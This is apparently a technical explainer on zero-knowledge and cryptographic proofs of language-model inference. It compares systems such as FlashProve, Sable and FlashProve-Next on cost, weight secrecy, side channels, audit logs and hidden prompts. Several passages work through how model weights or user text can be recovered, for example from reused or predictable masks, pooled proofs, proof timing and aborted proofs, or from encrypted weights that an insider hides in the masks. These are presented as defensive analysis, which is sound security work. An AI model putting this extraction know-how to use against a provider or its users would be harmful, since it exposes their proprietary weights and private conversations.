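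Sable's main measurements are for Qwen2.5-32B on one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU. The prover takes 92.5 seconds for a sequence of 4,096 tokens, which costs 6.4 cents at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. Proving four such sequences together takes 253 seconds in total and costs 4.4 cents per sequence, because they share the work on the weights. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds and costs 28 cents, because the work for attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

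Solberg puts the overhead at 41 to 50 times, relative to Sable's own engine for the integer version. Relative to SGLang, an ordinary serving program, using 8-bit floating-point numbers, it is about 90 times. Both comparisons use sequences with only about 16 generated tokens. The ratio is lower when more of the text is generated and less is prompt, because serving then takes longer while proving time hardly changes. Sable's engine takes 37 milliseconds to generate each token, so it would need about 38 seconds for a sequence with 1,000 generated tokens, and the proof would take only 2.4 times as long. The ratio would be higher for a provider that generates replies for many customers at once, because it uses its GPU far more efficiently.

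A slow baseline can also make a prover's overhead look small. On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable's overhead is 17 times for 4,096 tokens, mainly because its engine takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token. The overhead is 41 times when measured against prompt processing alone.

Attestable, a company that has not published its code, reports results for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company calls them alpha results and gives neither the total proving time nor the memory requirement.

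| System and model | GPU | Sequences | Tokens per second | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 24 of 1,024 tokens | 111 | 19 MB per request | 17 s on 24 threads |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 1 of 4,096 | 44 | 135 MiB | 19 s on one core |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4 of 4,096 | 65 | 239 MiB | 27 s on one core |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 1 of 16,384 | 41 | 346 MiB | 40 s on one core |
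| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 1 of 16,384 | 53 | 4 to 8 MiB | under 1 s |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 4 of 4,096 | 77 | 4 to 8 MiB | under 1 s |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems because FlashProve hides the weights and Sable doesn't, the GPUs differ, and Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Solberg divides the proving time by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens, which gives 0.56 picoseconds for FlashProve and 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable needs 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds, partly because its work on attention and on all 30.5 billion weights doesn't shrink when fewer experts are active.

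DeepProve works with much smaller models and proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Song reports that proving one reply from Qwen3-0.6B under FlashProve-Next's looser statement takes 450 seconds of GPU time. That model has about a fiftieth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B.

These systems are much faster than earlier ones. Infobae cites Anthropic's figure that VerInf takes 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Maverick, roughly 900 times as long as FlashProve takes for a single request. Some estimates exaggerate how slow older systems are, though. Karvonen and colleagues repeat a calculation that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply. The calculation multiplies zkLLM's 803 seconds by 2,000, but according to Solberg's comparison, those 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model.

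### Which method suits which situation?

At FlashProve's measured overhead, proving even 1% of similar requests would add 70 to 95% to a provider's GPU bill. To keep the increase below 5%, the provider could prove only about one request in 1,400 to 1,900. Full proofs therefore make sense for a few important replies, or for random audits in which the provider learns that a request was selected only after answering it. A provider could combine such audits with attested hardware for all other requests. The audits would catch a frequent bug in the attested code, and the hardware would make occasional cheating harder.

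| Method | Who or what the checker must trust | Access the checker needs | Cost | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | Provider's entire serving system | Public key, prompt, reply | Almost nothing | A trusted developer behind an untrusted router |
| Attested hardware | Inference code, firmware, chip maker, whoever has physical access | Measurement of examined code | Close to ordinary serving | A hosting company in someone else's secure data centre |
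| Re-execution, Token-DiFR | Checker's own model, software and threshold | Weights, full prompt, seed | One fast pass per checked reply | Hosts of open models; evaluators with access |
| Activation fingerprints | The same, and the provider's choice of tokens | Weights, full prompt, fingerprints | One fast pass and a few bytes per token | Finding compressed or substituted models quickly |
| Refereed delegation | One honest, correct server of two; the referee | Both replies; the disputed operation | At least two runs | Open models with several independent hosts |
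| Sampled openings of a trace | Statistical behaviour of the model | Commitment and opened values | Milliseconds for the prover | Repeated audits backed by penalties |
| Full proof | Verifier, commitment and specification | Commitment, prompt, reply, proof | Dozens of times the GPU time of serving | Important replies from a provider the customer distrusts |

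## What keeps the model's weights secret?

Zero knowledge keeps the weights secret only if the provider's own prover follows the protocol, whereas soundness protects the verifier from every possible prover. If the prover fails to mask the weights, every verifier still accepts its proofs because the statements are true. Customers may then be able to work out the weights from proofs they have already downloaded. The provider must therefore trust the prover, its source of random numbers and the software that sends out the proofs.

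A weight leak is permanent, unlike a rejected proof, which the provider can replace. Leaks don't harm the verifier, however. Song points out that FlashProve-Next would remain sound even if every secret leaked, because the soundness theorem already assumes a cheating provider who knows them all.

### What does it mean to reveal nothing?

Cryptographers define zero knowledge with a *simulator*, a program that gets the public statement but not the witness and has to produce output that nobody can distinguish from a real proof. If such a program exists, customers could run it themselves without the weights and get equally informative output, so they learn nothing from a real proof except that the statement is true.

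A small protocol shows how a provider can prove that it knows a single secret weight $w$ without revealing it. The provider has already published a hiding commitment to $w$. As in *zkLLMPoT*, the commitments can be added together and multiplied by known numbers. Anyone can therefore combine the commitment to $w$ with a commitment to another value $m$ to compute the commitment to $m + ew$, where $e$ is a known number.

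1. The prover picks a random mask $m$ and sends a commitment to it.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge $e$.
3. The prover answers with $t = m + ew$ and the random value that opens the combined commitment.
4. The verifier checks that the answer fits.

Modulo 101, with $w = 25$, $m = 17$ and $e = 3$, the answer is 92. The customer learns nothing about $w$ from this answer, because for every possible weight exactly one mask gives 92.

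The simulator works backwards, picking $e$ and $t$ at random and then computing the only commitment to a mask that would pass the check. It doesn't need $w$, and its output has the same distribution as a real conversation. A cheating prover can't do this because it has to send its commitment before it learns $e$. When a hash function supplies the challenges, the analysis lets the simulator choose some of the hash function's outputs, which gives it a similar advantage.

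The designer decides what the simulator is given, and everything else counts as secret. In FlashProve-Next, the simulator gets the request, the visible reply, the `model_id`, the service's public rules, and the usage counts that such services already return, including the number of hidden reasoning tokens. It doesn't get the weights, the number of layers, the number formats or the hidden prompts. The standard is strict enough that even empty replies, which are allowed, need special handling. For an empty reply, the tree of intermediate values contains only padding, so its top hash would always be the same, and a simulator that output a random string there would be easy to recognise. Song therefore mixes a fresh random value into the top hash for each request.

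### How random values hide the weights

A plain hash hides a block of weights only from people who can't guess its contents. A block of four 4-bit weights has 65,536 possible values, and a laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second to find the match. *zkLLMPoT* describes the same danger for a row of compressed weights, where an auditor who suspected particular values could check them by recomputing the commitment. To prevent this, the prover includes a random value in each commitment. FlashProve-Next hashes each column of its encoded weights with a 256-bit random number, called a salt.

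Some commitments hide their contents perfectly, even from someone with unlimited computing power, because every possible content fits the commitment with some random value. zkLLMPoT uses such commitments. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a language model layer by layer, uses them for the values passed between layers. In both systems, however, a powerful enough computer could open a commitment to a false value. This arrangement suits the provider because customers can store proofs for decades, and a future breakthrough might help forgers but wouldn't reveal what old commitments contain. The perfect hiding in NanoZK depends on the prover drawing its random values uniformly, which the verifier can't check.

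The messages in the proof also need masks. In the matrix example used earlier for sumcheck, the correct polynomial was $40 + 18k + 2k^2$. Anyone can factor it into $(5 + k)(8 + 2k)$ and so learn, up to a constant factor, how the entries of the two matrices combine. If one matrix contains secret weights, this is a leak. A common remedy, which FlashProve-Next uses too, is to add a random polynomial:

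1. The prover commits to a random polynomial, say $11 + 70k + 33k^2$, and states that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 24 modulo 101.
2. The verifier draws a random multiplier, say 5.
3. The prover sends the original polynomial plus five times the random one, which is $95 + 65k + 66k^2$ modulo 101.
4. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to $100 + 5 \times 24$, which is 18 modulo 101. They do.

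The polynomial the verifier sees is now random, except that it has the right total. At the end of the sumcheck, the verifier still needs a value that depends on the weights, so the prover adds random entries to the committed data to mask that value as well.

Spot checks of the committed data open parts of the encoded weights, so they need their own protection. A Reed–Solomon code treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores its values at many points. For the weights 3 and 7, the polynomial is $3 + 7X$, and any two of its values reveal both weights. Suppose the provider adds a random coefficient and commits to $3 + 7X + 50X^2$, with arithmetic modulo 101. The value at $X = 1$ is 60, which is consistent with every pair of weights. But a second opening, at $X = 2$, gives 15, and the two values together imply that three times the first weight plus twice the second is 23.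 If an attacker also knows that the weights are whole numbers from 0 to 7, only three of the 64 possible pairs remain. A third opening reveals both weights. One random coefficient therefore protects against only one opening, and a commitment that will be opened many times needs many random coefficients.

### Repeated and predictable masks

With the mask 17 and the challenge 3, the prover's answer was 92. If it uses 17 again for another proof and the challenge is 10, the answer is 65. Anyone who has both proofs can subtract the answers:

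$$65 - 92 = (10 - 3)\,w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 7w = 74 \pmod{101} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w = 25.$$

Both proofs are valid, and no verifier has a reason to complain.

Masks can repeat by accident. If an operator restores a server from a snapshot, the random number generator may continue from its old state and produce the same masks for new prompts. The same can happen when the operator starts two servers from one disk image, or when a fixed random seed from the test environment ends up in the live service. Song's rules therefore require fresh masks for every proof attempt and forbid restoring masks from snapshots.

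Masks that never repeat can still be predictable. If a prover seeds its generator with the time in seconds, there are only 86,400 possible seeds for a given day. An attacker can try them all and identify the right one by checking each against the other random values in the proof. Once the attacker knows that the mask is 17, they can use the answer 92 to compute $w = (92 - 17)/3 = 25$ from a single proof.

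A more subtle mistake is to mask two related values with the same random factor. If the secrets are 6 and 9 and the factor is 20, the prover publishes 19 and 79 modulo 101. Each number looks random by itself, but dividing the first by the second reveals the ratio of the secrets, two thirds. FlashProve-Next's table lookups also publish a pair of related values. In the final measurements, which Song made after an audit, the prover multiplies them by independent random factors, so their ratio is random too.

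Other secrets do different damage if they leak. An attacker who had FlashProve-Next's salts could test guesses about the committed data offline. An attacker who had the secret key that drives its random sampling could predict future random choices and use each known reply to narrow down the model's token scores.

### How many proofs can one commitment support?

Sable has no masks, and Solberg calculated what would happen if a provider used it for a secret model. Sable stores the weights in columns of $2^{23}$ numbers and encodes each column as $2^{24}$ code symbols, in $2^{22}$ groups of four. Each proof opens 153 random groups in every column. Some groups come up more than once, so after $T$ proofs the expected share of groups that an observer has seen is

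$$1 - e^{-153T/2^{22}}.$$

Any half of the symbols determines the whole column. The share reaches one half when

$$T = \frac{2^{22}\ln 2}{153} \approx 19{,}000.$$

| Proofs collected | Share of each column's symbols seen | Cost of making the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6% | $64 |
| 5,000 | 16.7% | $320 |
| 10,000 | 30.6% | $640 |
| 19,000 | 50% | $1,200 |

The costs assume Sable's 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token sequence. All columns reach one half at about the same time, after which ordinary linear algebra recovers every weight in the model. The proofs can come from different customers who pool their files.

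Stopping at 18,000 wouldn't be safe either. Each symbol is an equation with about 8.4 million unknown weights, but the weights are small whole numbers, which narrows down the solutions as it did for the pair 3 and 7. In principle, about a quarter as many symbols contain enough information to determine a column, although extracting the weights from them would be much harder. Recomputing the commitment wouldn't help, because Sable's encoding uses no random values and would produce the same result.

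FlashProve's commitment is hiding, but the provider has to renew it after at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests in batches of 24. One GPU that needs 223 seconds per batch would take almost five years to reach this limit, while a hundred such GPUs would take about 18 days. Because the limit counts batches, a provider that proved each request separately would reach it after 688,127 requests. Beyond the limit, the zero-knowledge guarantee no longer applies, though the weights don't necessarily become readable at that moment.

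According to Song, every commitment that publicly opens parts of the same encoded data can keep that data secret for only a limited number of proofs, even if the prover adds fresh masks to each one, because the verifier has to read the original symbols. Sable opens 612 symbols per column in each proof, so a million extra random coefficients per column would cover only about 1,700 proofs.

FlashProve-Next avoids the limit by never publishing the symbols. The verifier's challenge still selects random positions in the encoded weights, but the prover uses the symbols and their Merkle paths as part of the witness and proves in zero knowledge that they are correct, so customers learn only the positions. This adds little work, about 12 million numbers to a proof with 5.25 billion. However, the circuit must now contain the hash function, and the verifier's guarantee is slightly weaker because the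 soundness proof needs an additional assumption about how that function behaves there. Song calls the assumption a heuristic that other systems of this type share.

The zero-knowledge theorem covers Song's original prover. For the newer, faster one, a complete simulator is still an open problem.

Solberg plans instead for the provider to keep the Sable proof private and give the customer only a second, zero-knowledge proof that the first is valid. Dalal reports that hiding with Succinct's VEIL adds only about 3% to the proving work. VEIL masks only the parts of a proof that involve hashing and wraps the rest, which is much smaller, in a separate zero-knowledge proof.

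### Timing, size and architecture

A simulator for the proof file doesn't cover other things the verifier can observe, such as how long the prover takes. In FlashProve, that time could reveal something about the weights, and according to Infobae, the developers left this risk unaddressed in the current version.

Proving time can depend on secrets in several ways. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a prover that loads only the experts it needs will finish sooner when all the tokens of a prompt go to the same few experts. A customer who times the proofs for chosen prompts could learn which kinds of text share experts. Random delays make this harder but don't prevent it. If the secret changes the time by 10 milliseconds and other causes make it vary by about a second, the difference starts to show when the customer averages 10,000 measurements.

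FlashProve-Next's design therefore releases each proof at a fixed deadline, even if it is ready early. The deadline has to allow for the slowest case, so customers wait longer than necessary for most proofs. Recording intermediate values during inference could also delay the reply itself, and Song has to assume that this delay depends only on public information.

The size of a message can reveal its contents even when it is encrypted. Cloudflare's *AIサービスでトークン長のサイドチャネル攻撃を軽減する* (2024) describes how researchers inferred the lengths of individual tokens from a chatbot's encrypted traffic, and how the company responded by adding random padding. For proofs, a fixed size is simpler and safer than random padding. FlashProve-Next pads its standard proofs to exactly 8 MiB. It also fixes the number of checks in each proof, so if the random selection picks the same item twice, the prover checks it twice.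 If the prover skipped repeats, a proof with fewer checks might show that the model has few parts of a certain kind.

FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, so customers and competitors can see the number of layers, their width and the number of experts. For an openly published model like Llama 4 Maverick, these details are already public, but companies with closed models often treat them as trade secrets. Song aims to hide them. This affects even small design choices, because if a proof showed which matrix a spot check had selected, customers could gradually work out the model's architecture from many proofs. The current version hides the architecture only partly. Its settings for ordinary dense models reveal their rough dimensions, and Song has postponed a common format that would make different architectures look the same.

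### When no proof arrives

When something goes wrong, the prover can stop without putting the verifier at risk, because the verifier then has no false proof to accept. But if the model's secret values caused the prover to stop, stopping reveals information about those values.

In Sable, an honest prover has to abort if a value inside the model leaves its permitted range. The customer can confirm that this happened in an open model by running the integer version, but if the model is closed, the customer would learn from a missing proof that some hidden value had crossed a known limit. In an ideal attack, the customer could raise one hidden value in 1,024 small steps by changing the prompt. They could find the step at which the proofs stop with ten requests, by halving the range each time, and would then know how strongly the model reacts to that change.

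Song shows that even very rare failures violate strict zero knowledge. Let an honest reply be unprovable with probability $q$, for a reason that depends on hidden values. The simulator doesn't know those values, so it can't tell which requests should fail. If it always delivers a proof, an observer can send $N$ requests and wait for a failure. The real service fails at least once with probability

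$$1 - (1 - q)^N.$$

For $q = 2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and $N = 2^{20}$ requests, this is about 63%, and zero for the simulator. Making the simulator fail at random just as often wouldn't solve the problem, because real failures tend to recur with the same prompts.

FlashProve-Next's target for an honest service is a total failure probability of at most $2^{-20}$ per reply, even when an attacker designed the prompt to cause failures. Failures that depend on hidden values must have probability zero, so the whole allowance is for crashes, broken hardware and other events unrelated to the model's secrets. In Song's example, a provider could meet the target by making up to four independent attempts before the deadline. If each attempt fails one time in 32, all four fail about once in a million replies.

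The other kind of failure can be eliminated only if the rounding tolerances accept every honest computation. Song proves that they do if the graphics processor's routines keep their rounding errors within stated limits. The millions of honest results that passed the check in tests support this assumption but can't establish it, because a single reply involves a huge number of operations and an attacker can search for unusual inputs. In one of Song's tests, a common default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, broke the limits by storing some partial sums with fewer digits. As a result, 2,268 of 3,024 rows from two kinds of matrix product in Qwen3-0.6B were outside the tolerance, by a factor of up to 31. Honest replies computed with this setting could have been unprovable. Using more precise arithmetic for these sums and for the token scores slowed the service by only 1.2 to 2.7%.

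If a provider disguised such a failure as a general outage, the timing would still leak information, because the outage would begin when a particular prompt arrived. Song's rules allow a public outage for a crashed machine, for instance, but not for a reply whose values were outside the tolerance. After such a reply, the provider must disclose the incident and then repair or withdraw the configuration, which limits the leak to earlier requests.

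If one in a million replies fails, this leak gives an observer at most about 21 bits of information over a million requests. The weights of FlashProve's test model take up about 200 GB, or 1.6 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the model this way. But 21 bits are enough to answer a few yes-or-no questions about a hidden prompt or the model's structure, and an attacker who finds a type of prompt that fails more often will learn more. Reusing a mask is far more dangerous, because two proofs with the same mask can be enough to expose the values it was meant to hide.

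### Checking the prover before its proofs leave

The provider needs to audit its prover even though the verifier doesn't. FlashProve's Lean theorems don't cover its actual prover, so people have to audit it by ordinary means, as Help Net Security notes. The most important code for secrecy is the part that draws random values, adds them to the data and writes the proof file. Machine-checked proofs about that part alone would be valuable.

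Errors in the arithmetic can leak secrets too. In the small protocol above, the prover commits to the mask 17 and should answer 92. If a faulty routine fails to add the mask, the prover answers 75. The verifier rejects this answer, but anyone who receives the proof can divide 75 by the challenge 3 to get the secret weight, 25. A provider should therefore run the verifier on every proof before releasing it. Checking a FlashProve proof takes about 21 seconds on one processor thread, or 504 seconds for a batch of 24. The GPU takes 223 seconds to make such a batch, so three threads per GPU would keep up. FlashProve-Next has such a self-check, and in Song's tests it withheld the proof when the server had secretly used a model compressed to 4 bits.

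Withholding a proof avoids one leak but may create another, because the customer notices the missing proof. If a random hardware error caused the fault, the provider can make a new proof with fresh masks before the deadline, and nobody outside will know. If a certain prompt always triggers the fault, new attempts won't help.

The verifier also can't detect masks that are wrong but consistent. If the random number generator fails and returns zero, the prover commits to a mask of 0 and answers 75, and the proof is valid. Finding such faults requires tests aimed at secrecy. One test is to prove the same statement twice and compare the files. When Song did this, the proofs had no 64-byte block of private data in common. This comparison would expose repeated masks, but not predictable ones or the shared factor in the example with 6 and 9. Another of Song's tests counts the values the proof reveals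 for each row of random numbers and confirms that the row has enough random numbers to mask them.

Randomness also makes testing harder. Solberg notes that under greedy decoding, a Sable proof depends only on its statement. Developers can therefore check a new version of the prover by comparing its proofs with the old version's. A zero-knowledge prover should produce a different proof every time. Developers can still compare two versions by giving both the same random seed, as long as the live service never uses that seed.

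This comparison also helps against an insider who modifies the prover. Masks and salts should look random, and encrypted weights also look random, so a malicious prover could use pieces of the encrypted model in place of random numbers. The proofs would pass every check, and an accomplice among the customers could collect and decrypt them. If one per cent of each 19 MB proof could hold encrypted weights, about a million proofs would leak a 200 GB model. A second, independently written prover with the same seed would produce different files, which would reveal the substitution. The seed is then as sensitive as the masks, and the provider has to erase it after the comparison.

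Isolation limits the damage from faults and intruders. The prover needs access to the weights but not to the internet, so it can run on a separate machine that passes files of a fixed size to a small release program. The release program can check the proofs, hold them until the deadline, and reject files whose padding contains anything but zeros, since a faulty program might leave fragments of memory there. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents protected virtual machines as a way to improve the security of weights. The physical attacks described earlier matter less here because the machine's owner is the party that wants protection, but they still matter if the provider rents its servers.

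If a commitment has a limited budget of proofs, all provers that use it must share one counter. The counter must survive crashes, and restoring a backup must not reset it to an earlier value. A limit per customer isn't enough, because customers can pass proofs to each other. A provider can make the budget last longer by proving only some requests. If it proves one in a hundred, a FlashProve commitment lasts for about 1.65 billion requests.

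### What ordinary replies give away

Every reply reveals something about the model, with or without a proof. Under greedy decoding, each token of a reply from Qwen2.5-32B shows that its score was at least as high as those of the other 152,063 entries in the vocabulary. An inference proof lets the customer verify this instead of taking the provider's word for it. People can also train another model to imitate a large collection of replies, a technique called distillation. Zero knowledge does not prevent this, because the simulator is given the replies too.

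Services that return the scores of possible tokens reveal more. Qwen2.5-32B computes its 152,064 scores from 5,120 internal numbers. Once someone has collected 5,120 independent lists of scores, every further list is, apart from rounding, a weighted sum of those. This reveals the model's width. FlashProve-Next's first version does not cover requests for token probabilities. A provider that returns these probabilities reveals this information through the service itself, however carefully its prover masks the proofs.

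## Who gets to see the prompts and replies?

The masks that protect a model's weights don't hide the conversation. *NanoZK*, for example, gives its simulator the prompt and the reply, so its zero-knowledge theorem assumes that whoever checks the proof already knows both. A user may object to an auditor reading a conversation about their health. A provider may want to keep its instructions and the model's hidden reasoning from users. Some users would rather not show their text to the provider at all. Designers can extend inference proofs to keep text from auditors and instructions from users, but keeping text from the provider requires running the model differently.

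### Keeping conversations from auditors

In the basic design, the prompt and reply are part of the statement, and the verifier needs them to recompute the challenges. An auditor who checks a thousand replies therefore needs the text of a thousand conversations. Deleting the text afterward wouldn't make a Sable proof private, because the proof contains intermediate values that depend on the prompt. Under greedy decoding, the proof depends only on the statement, so if the model is open, anyone who guesses the prompt can regenerate the proof and check whether it matches.

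The alternative is to commit to the conversation transcript and prove a property of the committed text:

1. When the server sends a reply, it hashes the prompt and the reply together with a random salt. It enters the hash in a log and sends the hash and the salt to the customer.
2. The customer recomputes the hash, which confirms that the log entry stands for this conversation.
3. The auditor later picks an entry and names a property, such as "an approved model wrote this reply".
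4. The prover makes a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a prompt, a reply and a salt that give the logged hash and have the property.
5. The auditor checks the proof against the hash and the weight commitment.

The text is now part of the private witness instead of the public statement. The extra hashing takes little time. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds to prove each 64-byte step of the hash function BLAKE3. A conversation of 4,096 tokens, at four bytes each, needs 256 steps, which adds less than a millisecond to a proof that takes over a minute.

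None of the three systems from November 2026 does this. FlashProve-Next comes closest because it publishes a hiding commitment to each turn of a conversation, but the commitments only link the turns, and the verifier still needs the request and the visible reply. In CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and LambdaClass, providers of open models commit first and are audited later. It avoids zero-knowledge proofs because of their computational overhead. Outside language models, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) points to OATH, which certifies that a model's decisions are fair while protecting users' data.

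The property must also be one that a program can calculate. A program can tell whether a reply contains a phrase from a list, or how a published classifier scores it, but not whether a doctor would consider the advice sound. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved that no zero-knowledge method works for every check that relies on an outside judge. In their argument, there are $2^m$ possible texts, and the judge applies $m$ tests to each, with results as random as coin flips. On average one text passes all the tests, and nobody can find it with a feasible number of questions to the judge. Suppose a company claims to hold such a text. A cheating company could pick any text and claim that it had passed. The auditor can expose the lie only by asking the judge about that text, so an auditor who reliably catches cheats must also learn the text when the company is honest.

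In the proposed solution, the judge, here a doctor, reads each conversation and signs the verdict. The prover then shows in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signature for the committed text. The auditor, who hasn't read the conversation, has to trust the doctor.

### What the auditor must trust about the log

A proof about a log entry can't show that the log is complete. A provider could answer some customers without logging anything, or fill the log with invented conversations that it ran through an approved model. The provider must publish the log before the auditor picks entries, because otherwise it could alter the selected ones.

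Customers can check whether their conversations are missing from the log. If the log is a Merkle tree, they need only a short list of hashes to confirm that a conversation is in it. If the provider leaves out 500 conversations and a random 1% of customers check, the chance that nobody notices is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1%. But the provider may know which customers never check, and a customer who wanted an unlogged service won't complain. Secure and complete logging of a model's inputs and outputs was still a topic for a break-out session in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

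The user also takes on a new risk, because an auditor may be able to recover private text from a valid proof if the provider's prover reuses a mask. Unlike a leak of the weights, which harms the company that ran the faulty code, this leak harms a user who could neither inspect the prover nor detect the fault.

### Several users in one proof

In Sable, proving four requests together costs about a third less per request. But the random seed for the batch comes from a hash of all four prompts, and the proof reveals values from all four computations. If a clinic and a law firm shared a batch, the clinic would need the law firm's prompts and replies to check its own. Solberg therefore limits a batch to one client's requests, unless the verifier is an auditor who may see all of them. A customer who sends one request at a time pays the higher price.

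Zero knowledge can remove this restriction. Song requires that a batch expose nothing about the other users in it. In FlashProve, the privacy of users who share a batch depends on the part of the secrecy argument that has not yet been formalized in Lean.

### A proof as lasting evidence

A customer can forward a proof to anyone, and every recipient can verify it. That helps in a dispute with the provider, but it also means that a leaked conversation can come with evidence that it is genuine.

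Such leaks are common, and Chiesa and colleagues list several. DeepSeek left a database with over a million log entries, including chat histories, open to the public. Hundreds of thousands of shared Grok conversations became searchable. Data brokers reportedly sold transcripts collected through browser extensions, some containing patient information that healthcare workers had typed in. Someone whose conversation leaks today can say that the text is invented, but if the proof leaks too, they can no longer deny that the model wrote those replies to those prompts. The proof doesn't identify who typed the prompts, though account data in the same leak might.

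For an open model with greedy decoding, the proof adds little, since anyone can run the integer version on the leaked prompt and compare the replies. With sampling, they would also need the nonce.

Cryptographers have a remedy, the *designated-verifier proof*, which shows that either the statement is true or the prover knows the customer's secret key. It convinces only the customer, who knows that nobody else has the key. The customer could have used the key to make the same proof for a false statement, so other people have no reason to trust it, and the customer can't use it against the provider in public. Both Solberg and Song chose proofs that anyone can check.

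### Hidden instructions and hidden reasoning

Many services put a system prompt in front of the user's text, and reasoning models write hidden text before the visible answer. A proof that the committed model gives the reply with *some* hidden text would be almost worthless, because the hidden text could be "Repeat the following", followed by whatever the provider wanted to send.

Sable allows no hidden text. If the provider adds a secret instruction at the start, its proof covers a longer sequence than the client's, and the verifier rejects it. Any reasoning the provider might otherwise hide must be in the client's sequence too. A user with an accepted proof therefore knows exactly what the model read and wrote, and a provider that insists on keeping its prompt secret can't use Sable.

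In FlashProve-Next, the provider commits to its hidden prompts and templates before any request arrives, as part of the `model_id`. It pads them to a standard length so that the commitment doesn't reveal how long they are. Inside every proof, the circuit opens this commitment and follows fixed rules to assemble the model's input from the templates and the user's request. It tokenizes each piece separately, so a user's text can't pass for one of the provider's control markers. The model generates new reasoning for each request, so the provider can't commit to it in advance. The reasoning is instead part of the witness, and the sampling rule applies to it as well as to the visible text.

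A user of FlashProve-Next can conclude that the hidden prompt matches the published `model_id`, but not that the prompt is harmless. If the prompt told the model to recommend a sponsor's products, every proof would still pass. To learn whether the prompt is harmless, users would need an evaluator who has read it or tested the service under the same `model_id`.

Long reasoning also weakens the guarantee for the visible reply, because Song counts hidden and visible tokens together. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer, the answer is 13% of the total, so a provider could replace all of it and stay well below the default threshold of one half. The chance that all 105 random samples miss the replaced tokens is about 1 in 2.4 million, but a provider can try again with fresh random values, and Song's analysis allows for up to $2^{64}$ tries. Users who care mainly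 about the visible answer would want a separate threshold for it.

### Keeping the text from the provider

An ordinary inference proof hides nothing from the provider, which runs the model on the user's text. Trusted hardware can keep that text from the machine's owner, as long as the hardware withstands attack. Several protocols from 2026 use cryptography instead and also let the user verify the result, but they all need a model with public weights.

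Merbaum and colleagues use a single untrusted server. The client performs the lighter steps, such as normalisation and attention, and sends the server only the vectors for the large matrix products. To hide a vector $x$, the client adds a random mask before sending it. The server multiplies the sum by the weight matrix $M$, and the client has to subtract $M$ times the mask. For an arbitrary mask, that would be as much work as the original product. The client therefore computes the mask as $Ge$, where $G$ is a public matrix and $e$ is a secret random vector with only a few nonzero entries. Anyone can compute $MG$ in advance, and the client then needs only a few of its columns:

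$$Mx = M(x + Ge) - (MG)e.$$

Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the server can't distinguish $Ge$ from a completely random vector. The client checks each product with the encoded version of Freivalds' check described earlier. Both secrecy and correctness depend on the client's own program, so a faulty or malicious server can't break either.

The private mode requires a round trip for every matrix product. A model with 80 layers and four rounds per layer would lose more than three seconds per token on a connection with a 10-millisecond delay. The mode is therefore meant for machines in one data centre, for instance a protected GPU that passes heavy computation to unprotected ones. In this setting, the trusted side takes 19 to 27 milliseconds per generated token with Qwen2.5-72B, excluding mask preparation. Over the internet, the practical option is a mode without secrecy, in which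 the server has access to the prompt. A laptop using this mode generates 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4.

Two servers can also share the work, as in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026). The protocol allows for both servers cheating but assumes that they don't collude. Neither learns anything about the queries, and the client verifies the result with data that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. The servers do no more work than for ordinary inference. A client needs 179 MB of storage to use Llama 2-70B, compared with 140 GB to run it locally. The protocol is 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, a two-server protocol from 2024 that hides the text but doesn't verify the result. Merbaum and colleagues point out that whoever prepares the verification data must also not collude with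 the server that does the computation.

Pal and colleagues start from any method that runs a model on hidden text and add a check that takes little compute. The provider can't read the input but may otherwise behave in any way. The user inserts three test tokens at random positions in the prompt and changes the attention rules so that these tokens and the real ones don't influence each other. The user compares the model's scores at the test tokens with correct scores that a trusted party computed in advance. In experiments with small Llama and Qwen models, the total difference between honest runs was at most 10.9, while a single step of further training changed the scores by at least 471.

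A provider can still skip some of the work. If it leaves out one random token of a 128-token prompt with three test tokens, it passes the check 98% of the time. A second version of the protocol therefore mixes one of 100 secret noise patterns into the real tokens, and a small trained module has to recognise the pattern at each position of the output. A provider that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern. But the module identifies the pattern correctly only about 99% of the time, even in honest output. If its errors were independent, an honest provider would fail at one or more of 128 positions 72% of the time. Users would have to tolerate some mismatches, and a provider could then skip a few tokens without being caught.

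| Protocol | What the user must assume | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merbaum and colleagues, private mode | The masks look random to the server | 19 to 27 ms of trusted GPU time per token, Qwen2.5-72B |
| Gupta and colleagues | Two servers don't collude; nor do the setup party and the computing server | 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA; 179 MB of storage for Llama 2-70B |
| Pal and colleagues, second version with SIGMA | Two servers don't collude; a trusted party prepared the test scores and trained the modules | 22 seconds per token, Llama-2-7B |

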